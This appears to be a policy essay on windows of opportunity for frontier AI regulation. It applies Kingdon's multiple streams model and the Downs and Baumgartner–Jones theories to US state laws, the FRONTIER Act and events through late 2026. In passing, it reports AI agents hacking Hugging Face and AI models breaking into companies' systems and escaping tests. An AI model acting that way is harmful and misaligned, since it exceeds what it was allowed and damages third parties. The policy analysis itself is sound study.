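# Timing and Windows of Opportunity for Frontier AI Regulation

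## What counts as an opening for frontier AI regulation

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Its history effectively begins with OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. For almost three years after that, no US state enacted a law aimed at frontier models. Then, within ten months, California, New York and Illinois each enacted one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, examines this series of laws. Throughout this time, Congress held hearings and circulated drafts but enacted nothing comparable.

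Political scientists use the term "policy windows", or openings, for short periods of productive policymaking. Advocates on every side plan around them, but proposals for frontier AI regulation mostly leave out timing. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five prominent plans on why, what, who and how to govern. It omits when, because the plans rarely discuss the order in which measures should come.

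### Frontier AI

"Frontier" is a relative word. Narayanan and colleagues apply it to systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. A statute needs a fixed threshold, and legislators have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. Illinois's SB 315 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, and has the heaviest duties. Only a handful of companies qualify today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. More will cross the computing threshold as computation gets cheaper, even if their models are not close to the most capable.

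Much of what newspapers call AI regulation falls outside this definition. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, dealt with the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and applied to hospitals and banks as well as to OpenAI.

### Four kinds of rule

Statutes are the most binding form of regulation, because courts and prosecutors enforce them and removing one normally takes another statute or a court ruling. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarises it as requiring developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois added yearly audits by outside firms. Statutes can be slow to take effect, however. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but its main duties begin on 1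 January 2028.

Agencies such as the Commerce Department can also bind companies, within the powers Congress has given them. Formal agency rules usually go through public comment and take a while to make or unmake, but agencies also have faster tools. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had completely rescinded the controls by the end of the month.

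An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to act, but it generally puts no new duties on private companies by itself. A president can also cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. In June 2026, President Trump did much the same to a Biden-era directive on military and intelligence use of AI.

Voluntary commitments are the least binding. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it "morally binding". They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they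 apply. Voluntary commitments can also be short-lived. In October 2023, at the British government's request, OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk and assigned part of the work to a team called Superalignment. Narayanan and colleagues note that OpenAI has since disbanded the team and that some of the other provisions no longer apply.

Statutes have the most force, followed by agency rules, executive orders and voluntary commitments. Instruments with more force are generally harder to reverse. Speed also matters. The accord came seventeen days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for a slowdown. Because of Congress's procedures, no statute would have passed in that time.

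### The route of a federal bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the usual sequence. A member introduces a bill, which goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee's chair picks the few bills that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, majority leaders then decide what reaches the floor. In the Senate, opponents can delay a bill by prolonging debate (the filibuster), and ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president may veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are so rare that Congress normally bargains with the president beforehand. Bills that have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress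 die, and their sponsors have to start again. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill on frontier safety, is still at an early stage in Congress. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a broader AI package on 4 June 2026. They split it up because the full package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. In mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. By the end of November Trahan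 was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Sponsors who doubt that a bill can pass alone try to attach it to a must-pass bill, usually the defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The measures could still be dropped, as a similar one was a year earlier when Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to remove it. Even if all three become law, they would not count as frontier safety statutes, because they put no safety duty on anyone who trains a model.

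Defence bills often pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and 3 January when the outgoing members still hold their seats. Congress has met in one after every election since 2000 and has used these sessions to enact 49 regular spending acts, among other laws, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026). An outgoing majority can still pass major legislation. In 1994, after an election that changed the majority, the House came back for one day and the Senate for two to put a new world trade agreement into US law. In the current session, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance a bill speeding up permits for energy projects, and Trump signed it on 3 December. That bill had a text that well over 60 senators and the president could accept, whereas the FRONTIER Act's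 two authors have not yet agreed on one.

### Preemption

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. It may set a ceiling that states cannot exceed, or a floor that lets stricter state laws stand. The bluntest attempt at preemption was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which failed in a 99–1 Senate vote in 2025 (Mintz, *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook*, 2026). The administration then tried to act without Congress through an executive order of 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes that the order did not itself repeal or invalidate any state law.

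As a statute, the FRONTIER Act could preempt state law, which the order could not. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's November rewrite would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed.

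A federal opening could leave frontier developers with fewer obligations than they have now, if Congress adopted a rule that capped what states can require and imposed only weak duties of its own. Any count of adopted rules therefore has to record whether each one increased or reduced developers' obligations.

### A definition that can fail

The phrase "policy window" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who held that change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A plainer definition, which is easier to test, is a limited period when the monthly chance that a particular body adopts a particular kind of rule is well above its usual level.

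Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the chance of adoption is 1% a month in normal times and 10% a month during a window of six months. The chance of at least one adoption in six months is one minus the chance of six blank months in a row:

- normal times: 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%
- window: 1 − 0.90⁶ ≈ 47%

The window makes success about eight times as likely. At the normal rate, advocates would need a little over five years to reach the same 47% chance. Yet slightly more than half of such windows close without a law passing, so a single outcome is poor evidence of whether a window was open. If an observer starts out thinking that a window is equally likely to be open or shut, a law passing within the six months should raise their confidence that it was open to about 89%. If no law passes, their confidence should fall only to about 36%.

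Nobody knows the base rate at which Congress passes frontier safety statutes. It passed none in the 48 months after ChatGPT's release. If the chance were a steady 6% a month, a gap that long would occur only about one time in twenty, so the true average is probably lower, but 1% and 0.1% are both easily consistent with the record.

The mistake to avoid is calling a window open because a law passed. Three state laws in ten months, after none in almost three years, look exactly like an opening, and perhaps there was one. But if the laws are the only evidence for the opening, the opening cannot explain the laws. It is just as bad to decide after a defeat that the window was never really open. A fair test names the body, the kind of rule and the dates in advance, using signs that anyone can see before the vote:

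- **Text.** A finished bill with sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act had this in July 2026, and so did the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down.
- **A willing chair.** Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has already published principles that include enforceable standards and audits before release, according to a November 2026 analysis in the National Law Review.
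- **Time on the calendar.** When the company leaders made their appeals in September 2026, the House had one working week left before a break that ran past the midterm elections.
- **The veto.** Trump's response that month, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported, was to call the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".
- **A vehicle.** A must-pass bill whose managers have agreed to carry the measure.
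- **Incidents and industry positions.** OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. Anthropic backed the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) noted.
- **Polls.** In an October 2026 survey 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. This is probably the weakest sign: if large majorities say so in every survey, polling cannot tell one month from another.

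By these signs, September 2026 was a poor month for passing a statute, despite the alarm. The bills existed and the incidents were recent, but the calendar and the veto both made enactment unlikely. Anyone following the news could have known this on the 16th.

Two forecasts for the next Congress, both made before it met, differ on the prospects for legislation. The National Law Review analysis says comprehensive legislation may not pass unless a major AI incident occurs. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a group that favours mandatory audits, is more hopeful and sees "real dealmaking potential".

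### Five test cases

The theories can be applied to five episodes since 2022, none of which has produced a federal frontier safety statute. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) described bills and discussion drafts circulating in the Capitol, with no consensus on the core of a final law or on preemption. Companies moved first in two of the five episodes, which fits poorly with theories that political scientists built by studying legislatures and protest movements.

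| Case | Date | First mover | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ChatGPT | November 2022 to end of 2023 | OpenAI, then governments | Release of ChatGPT | Voluntary commitments and a US executive order |
| California's SB 1047 | February to September 2024 | State legislators | No single event; fear of catastrophic harm | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| State frontier laws | September 2025 to July 2026 | State legislators | Inaction in Congress | Statutes in California, New York and Illinois |
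| Incidents and company appeals | Summer to 29 September 2026 | AI companies | Hacking by AI agents; calls for a slowdown | Voluntary White House accord |
| After the midterms | From 3 November 2026 | Voters and incoming majorities | Change of control in Congress | Bills and drafts only, as of 4 December |

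## How problems, proposals and politics come together

John Kingdon, of the University of Michigan, wanted to know why officials in Washington take up some subjects and not others. Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in or around the federal government. Scholars now call the account in his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) the multiple streams model, and it is one of the most widely used theories of policymaking. *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg) cites reviews that found 645 journal articles applying it between 2000 and 2022.

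Kingdon's main claim is that problems do not produce their own solutions. Specialists work on proposals for years without a crisis to attach them to. Problems come and go, and elections change who is in power, usually for unrelated reasons. Someone therefore has to bring problems, proposals and politics together while all three are available. If Kingdon was right, neither an alarming AI incident nor a well-drafted bill will produce a law by itself.

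### Assumptions and streams

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. They described organisations as collections of "choices looking for problems" and solutions looking for questions to answer (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). In this model, people are just as likely to start with a favourite remedy and look for a problem it could solve as they are to identify a problem, compare the remedies and pick the best.

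Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, lists the assumptions behind the model, starting with ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define as having more than one way of thinking about the same problem. If a chatbot helps a stranger break into a company's network, that might be a matter for product liability law, national security or the police, and more facts about the break-in won't settle which. Time is also scarce, so officials can attend to only a few subjects at once. People drift in and out of the process, and few fully understand how it works.

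The model also assumes that officials often have unclear preferences until someone presents them with a choice. *From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, gives the example of a social democratic government asked to cut unemployment benefits. It would normally refuse, but might agree if someone persuaded it that the cuts would reduce unemployment.

The **problem stream** consists of the conditions that officials think they ought to do something about. They learn of these conditions through indicators such as a housing-cost index, focusing events such as floods, and feedback on existing programmes. Sometimes a symbol is enough to draw their attention, as when Knut, a polar bear born in Berlin Zoo, came to stand for global warming. Somebody still has to persuade officials that a condition is a problem and what kind of problem it is. Later scholars call this person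 a problem broker.

In the **policy stream**, civil servants, academics, lobbyists and consultants circulate ideas. Kingdon compared it to a "primeval soup" in which most ideas die. Advocates spend years "softening up" their colleagues with papers, speeches and draft bills. To survive, a proposal has to be technically feasible, fit the values of the specialists who judge it, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of winning politicians' votes. A law requiring safety audits of frontier models, for example, isn't technically feasible if nobody knows how to audit one.

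The **politics stream** consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. Kingdon warned that the mood officials perceive can differ from what polls find. Herweg and colleagues cite a study of German labour market reform in which key politicians misjudged the mood.

### Coupling, windows and why they shut

*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells the story that opens Kingdon's book, the origin of health maintenance organisations. In the early 1970s, policymakers in Washington were worried about the cost of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Several remedies were under discussion, but none quite fitted the problem. Paul Ellwood, who ran a health policy group in Minneapolis, had a proposal ready for private organisations that would compete for members and provide all their care for a fixed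 fee. The Nixon administration needed a health initiative and took up his proposal, and Congress passed a statute in 1973.

Joining a problem to a proposal in this way is called "coupling", and people like Ellwood are called policy entrepreneurs. They can work inside government or outside it, so researchers identify them by the time, energy, reputation or money they put into an idea. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) writes that successful ones frame the problem, have a solution ready, and recognise the moment to push it.

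Some windows are predictable because they come with annual budgets, scheduled elections or the known expiry dates of programmes. Others open without warning, after an accident or a sudden resignation. The annual defence bill is a predictable window for AI measures, while the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 opened one without warning.

What officials look for also depends on which stream opens the window. After a disaster they look for a remedy, whereas the winners of an election already have remedies and look for problems that justify them.

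Kingdon gave five reasons why windows shut:

- Participants think they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.
- They fail to get action and stop spending effort on it.
- The event that opened the window drops out of view.
- The people whose arrival opened it leave office.
- Nobody has a workable proposal, and the chance passes.

According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows of opportunity close unused because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has considered the options from scratch. Advocates therefore have to prepare their proposals before anybody wants them. The years before ChatGPT are important for frontier AI regulation for this reason.

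### The proposals available before ChatGPT

Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied those years using federal documents. AI.gov listed 66 "key strategic documents" on AI from 2016 to 2020, including strategies, technical reports, budgets and requests for information. Schiff dropped a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI, leaving 63 documents and about 2,300 pages. He labeled them paragraph by paragraph, using 51 labels that covered problems, solutions, focusing events, indicators, framings of the issue, and mentions of experts or the public. More than 4,100 paragraphs received at least one label. He also calculated each label's share within each document so that long documents would not dominate the results.

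He sorted most of the labels by type of policy. "Traditional" labels concerned growth, military strength and skilled workers, while "transformative" ones concerned fairness, rights and inequality. He put privacy, safety, transparency and trust in a "hybrid" group because officials often valued them as a way to get people to adopt AI.

Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 of the 63 documents and ethics in only 12, even though ethics came up in almost as many documents (57) as innovation (59) and in far more than geopolitics (37). Fairness and bias appeared as a problem in 41 documents, yet all five transformative problems together made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. The most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits.

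The gap was wider for solutions, where four traditional ones accounted for 53% of all mentions: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training. Officials named ethical problems in their introductions and mission statements but seldom proposed specific solutions to them. Many documents called for public participation, but only 24 proposed concrete public engagement, and the detailed plans were mostly for engaging experts.

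Schiff used Kingdon's survival tests to suggest why. Some ethical proposals looked technically unready. The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, reported in 2019 that people broadly agreed on including ethics in AI standards, but that "it is not clear how that should be done". Other proposals, such as redistributive taxes, probably went beyond what American officials would accept. His third explanation was that each agency turned broad goals into the work it already did. The road safety agency, for example, could deal with crashes involving self-driving cars, but not with inequality.

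Schiff found few mentions of focusing events, 274 compared with 4,689 mentions of problems. Nearly 96% of the events were traditional, and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, a well-publicised harm, were almost absent. However, five of his seven event categories were traditional, including AI victories at games and even expert warnings, which makes the 96% less striking.

The study has other limits, most of which Schiff points out. He did all the coding alone, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. The documents come mainly from executive agencies and leave out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. Counting paragraphs also can't distinguish a serious commitment from a stock phrase. And very little in the documents was about frontier AI as the term is now used. They are still good evidence that at the end of 2020 the government had many plans ready for research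 and training, some for standards and risk assessment, and very few that would bind a developer.

### From ChatGPT to the end of the 118th Congress

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks before the 118th Congress met with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. A former congressional staff member, writing in Tech Policy Press (2024), recalls that the real shock came in February 2023, when the *New York Times* put a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot on its front page. The staff member writes that this "was different" from earlier technology journalism that had caught lawmakers' attention during the writer's three years on the Hill.

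At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. According to Vox, the lawyer Andrew Tutt had already proposed in 2017 that a body like the Food and Drug Administration should approve certain algorithms before release. Tutt's proposal had existed for six years before a problem arose that it could be attached to, much as Kingdon would have expected. The later discussion of company-led openings covers Altman's motives.

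In June, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, promised prompt legislation. In July, seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. By then, 24 governance experts, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a plan for frontier models that included risk assessment before release, outside audits and, in extreme cases, fines. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework centred on a licensing body.

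President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Unusually, it put duties on private companies, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Illinois later used the same figure in SB 315. The order lasted until Trump returned to office.

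Meanwhile, Schumer held three briefings to teach senators about AI, along with nine "AI Insight Forums", all closed to the public, as Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports. The forums and related briefings included more than 150 experts over nearly a year. In May 2024 Schumer's bipartisan group published a "roadmap". *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation* (2024) criticises it for offering few specifics beyond a request for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, and for leaving the rules to unnamed "relevant committees". The focus on research money is less surprising given Schiff's counts, since agencies had been recommending such funding for years.

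The committees then had about seven months. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee had to reschedule a markup several times. The committee's most important AI bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given a legal basis to the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored it, and industry backed it. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee, saw it as an extension of Biden's approach and offered an amendment to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything similar. No other senator supported the amendment, but Cruz and a few other Republicans kept this bill and others out of must-pass legislation.

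Schumer said that he and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of 2024, but that Senate Republicans backed out after the November election. In December, a House task force published a bipartisan report, which R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes as often general, with important details left for later. The Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a frontier AI law.

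### Which stream was missing?

Congress had proposals to consider, although Vox found in mid-2023 that government leaders were offering "principles, rather than programming". The former staff member writing in Tech Policy Press points out that dozens of relevant proposals were already before Congress, some left over from the previous one. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the 118th Congress alone.

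But a count of bills is a poor measure of whether the policy stream was ready, because it includes bills on any AI subject. One bill in that Congress would have set up shared computing for researchers and another would have let victims sue over fake pornographic images, but neither would have put a safety duty on OpenAI. The main ideas for regulating frontier developers in 2023 were licensing and pre-release testing, which existed as testimony, an academic paper and a framework. They were also weak on Kingdon's tests. Reliable methods for finding dangerous capabilities were still in development, and some libertarian groups feared that rules would be written to suit the largest companies.

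A second possibility is that the problem was never clear. "AI" was on everyone's agenda in 2023, but the term covered copyright, privacy, discrimination, bioweapons and loss of control, each with its own advocates and remedy. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for frontier safety law, recalls an unusual consensus that urgent action was needed. But the Center for American Progress's *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* describes sharp disagreement over whether new legislation was needed and how much it should cover. Both accounts can be true, because members could easily agree that AI was a problem while having different problems in mind.

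The third candidate is politics, and the Future of AI Innovation Act is the best evidence for it. The bill had a finished text, sponsors from both parties and industry support. It cost little and required nothing of developers. It came close to passing every test in the policy stream and still failed. A bill that imposed real duties would probably not have done better in the same months. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) traces how AI policymaking that at first looked bipartisan became partisan, which fits what happened to this bill.

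The missing stream therefore seems to have changed from proposals to politics. In 2023 officials were eager to regulate but had no text to vote on. By the summer of 2024 they had at least one text, but the politics had become less favorable.

| Condition | Second half of 2023 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised problem | Yes, but several competing versions | Yes, with less urgency |
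| Ready proposal | Licensing and testing, in outline only | A modest bill on government testing; nothing binding with similar support |
| Favourable politics | Leaders keen, votes untested | A few Republicans blocking, then an election |
| Outcome | Voluntary commitments and an executive order | No statute |

The 2024 column is more certain than the 2023 one. Nobody brought a binding frontier bill to a vote in 2023, so we don't know whether the Republican House would have rejected one. The politics may never have been favourable, and the forums may only have obscured this for a year.

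If the delay was decisive, the forums were probably its main cause. Schumer used the period of greatest attention to educate senators, and his roadmap came out less than six months before an election. But if most senators didn't understand the subject, skipping the forums might only have produced a bad bill sooner.

The White House coupled the streams quickly by issuing an executive order, which needs no votes in Congress, but this may also have made a statute harder to pass. Kingdon says a window can close because people believe they have dealt with the problem. Some members of Congress may have believed this after the October 2023 order, although there is little direct evidence of it. There is better evidence that the order gave Republicans something to oppose. Cruz objected to one bill because he associated it with Biden, even though Republican colleagues had sponsored it. Something similar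 happened with the parties reversed in June 2026. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports Cantwell saying that Democrats had been "willing to talk" before a recent order by Trump. She answered "It's June" when asked whether Congress could still pass something that year.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't rely on streams, is that the 118th Congress failed to pass AI legislation because Congress rarely passes broad technology laws. On this view, the details of 2023 hardly matter. Congress has failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, despite support in both parties, because members disagree about preemption and about who can sue. R Street Institute expects the same disputes to obstruct AI legislation. This explanation is probably largely right, but it doesn't account for the failure of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which was a narrow bill reportedly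 blocked because of its association with Biden.

### Explaining afterwards, predicting beforehand

Attributing the 2023 failure to a missing text and the 2024 failure to missing votes is open to the standard criticism of Kingdon's model, that it can explain any outcome after the fact. Problems, proposals and politicians are always present, so after any defeat a researcher can pick the weakest of the three and call it the missing stream. Cairney and Zahariadis write that some scholars use the policy window as a "deus ex machina" to rescue an explanation.

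"A River Runs Through It?" (Jones et al., 2016) reviewed 311 articles that applied the multiple streams model between 2000 and 2013. The great majority were case studies, and they used the main concepts inconsistently. According to Herweg and colleagues, this review and others found that most scholars did not test the model's hypotheses. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, attribute this to the model's intuitive appeal and low "barrier to entry". Anyone can apply the metaphor of streams and windows to a case without learning much other theory.

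Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015) tried to answer the charge in *Straightening the three streams* by writing definitions that a researcher could check and deriving hypotheses that could turn out false. They also separated getting a subject onto the agenda from getting a law adopted, which Kingdon's readers tend to merge. For adoption, they added a second round of coupling, in which a "political entrepreneur", someone in elected office, seeks a majority and uses concessions, package deals or manipulation to win over or get around anyone who can block the bill. Young was doing this in December 2024 when he offered to rename and edit his bill to suit its opponents. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer designed this version for parliamentary systems, and others have since adapted the model to the European Union and to autocracies.

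The core hypothesis concerns the agenda. A subject becomes more likely to rise when a window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes it. The later guide by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explains how to check each part:

- **Problem:** an indicator, event or piece of feedback has drawn officials' attention, and a problem broker has convinced them that it matters.
- **Proposal:** at least one option passes all the survival tests.
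- **Politics:** an influential officeholder actively supports the proposal and is willing to build a majority. The majority need not exist yet.
- **Window:** either the government, the legislature or the national mood has changed, or a problem has become relevant enough for officials to act on. The surest sign of relevance is that they fear losing their seats over it.

These definitions make the model easier to prove wrong, and parts of it do not fit frontier AI. In 2023 AI rose quickly on the congressional agenda, with hearings, forums and a large number of bills, but it is hard to name a member who thought they would lose their seat over frontier AI. Either fear for re-election is too strict a sign of a problem window when the technology is new, or something other than a problem window caused the rise. AI also rose on the agenda while the policy stream was not ready by the guide's own standard.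 The hypothesis is only that readiness makes a rise more likely, so one exception doesn't refute it, but the exception suggests that an issue needs less preparation to get attention than a policy needs to be adopted.

Companies are the more serious problem for the model. Herweg and colleagues follow Kingdon in holding that interest groups don't open windows, because they mostly block or adjust proposals already on the agenda. ChatGPT's release can just about count as a focusing event, even though it was a product launch. The company leaders' appeals of September 2026 are much harder to fit, because the companies themselves were telling the government that there was a problem and asking it to act. *Interest groups in multiple streams* (2015) argues, from cases in German labour policy and European chemicals regulation, that interest groups can take part in all three streams, a revision that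 describes AI companies better than the original model does.

Hemesath (2025) argues in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that the model's idea of ambiguity is too narrow and leaves out cases where decision-makers lack basic knowledge. Senators in 2023 faced both ambiguity and a lack of knowledge. They disagreed about what kind of problem AI was, and nobody could tell them what the next AI model would be able to do. Another forum might have helped with the disagreement, but it would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

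Better definitions are useful only if people apply them. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg say that the tools now exist and that scholars have no excuse for telling stories instead. Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, is more doubtful and expects added rigour to appeal to a small core of specialists, but not to the many people who have read only Kingdon.

A proper test also needs windows that opened and produced no law, because successes alone can't show that readiness made any difference. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute, so its failures can't be compared with a success. State legislatures are more useful, since some have adopted frontier laws and others haven't. A researcher could record each state's bills, sponsors and committee support before the vote, then see whether the states that looked ready passed more. Politicians' online posts might help show when each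 stream developed, as *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* tries to separate talk about problems from talk about solutions.

The next Congress is a chance to test the model. Control is changing, so by the model's definition a political window opens in January 2027. The summer's hacking incidents have supplied a problem, and Cantwell might become the officeholder who builds a majority. The proposal is the least ready part, because Trahan is still rewriting the FRONTIER Act. If she finishes a text that both parties will sponsor and Cantwell takes it up, the core hypothesis implies that frontier safety should move up the agenda in 2027, with hearings and markups that the 2026 bill never got. If committees take no action on such a bill all year, that would count against the model. Enactment is a separate question and harder to predict, since the second round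 of coupling would have to win over 60 senators and the president.

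## How attention to AI risk jumps and fades

Kingdon's model lists what has to be in place before a new policy can pass. It explains less about how long officials keep paying attention, or why an issue that hardly anyone in Congress discussed one year can fill the calendar the next. Three other accounts address those questions. The economist Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in a problem. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why governments ignore most pressure for change and then react very strongly to some of it. Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied what happens after accidents and disasters. All three accounts can be applied to the events of 2026, when AI models repeatedly broke into real companies' systems during tests.

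### Downs and the loss of public interest

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long Americans would stay interested in pollution. He thought that most public "crises" follow a cycle of growing interest and then boredom, and that the cycle has little to do with whether conditions are improving. It has five stages:

1. Pre-problem. Conditions are bad, and usually worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
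2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event brings the problem to public notice, and politicians promise to solve it quickly.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice, often from those who benefit from things as they are. Smog comes largely from cars, for example, and millions of people want to keep driving.
4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, and others are simply bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
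5. Post-problem. The issue gets occasional bursts of interest, but most of the agencies and programmes created at the height of concern survive.

The third stage is probably the most dangerous for frontier AI regulation. Safety testing is easy to support until people hear that it might delay a product they use or shrink the country's lead over China.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to have three traits: only a minority suffers from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Frontier AI has the first two. Few people have been hurt directly so far, while many use the products and a handful of very rich companies sell them. The third trait is doubtful, because an AI system that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is exciting. Downs's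 example was the race riots of the 1960s. Interest in the problems behind them stayed high while television showed riots every night, and fell sharply when the riots, or at least the coverage, stopped. If AI is similar, attention will last about as long as the incidents do.

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than counts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used the US government's official manual to count 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. For example, 67% of the changes in environmental organisations happened in the 1970s.

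After the peak, activity fell but did not return to its old level. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Growth in government as a whole could explain part of that, and activity in housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was about the same afterwards as before. Still, the finding gives advocates a reason to care about which institutions a burst of attention leaves behind, because an agency with a budget and staff keeps producing policy after the public loses interest.

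### Why institutions move in jumps

Baumgartner and Jones began by asking why most policies hardly change from one year to the next even though problems, proposals and politicians are always changing, which Kingdon's model does not explain. Their explanation, as Brookings summarises it, was the "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the decisions about it.

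Because its attention is limited, Congress leaves most subjects to specialists, who make small adjustments, and this makes policy monopolies possible. A monopoly depends on a "policy image", the common understanding of what the issue is about. If that image changes from a technical matter to a public danger, other committees and agencies claim jurisdiction over part of the issue, senior politicians get involved, and policy can change a lot in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium".

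Before ChatGPT, federal documents treated AI mostly as a source of innovation. A model that breaks into a company's network encourages people to see AI as a security threat, and it involves different parts of government. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. A Senate subcommittee on disaster management is handling the inquiry into that month's hacking, whereas earlier AI bills went mainly to committees on commerce and science.

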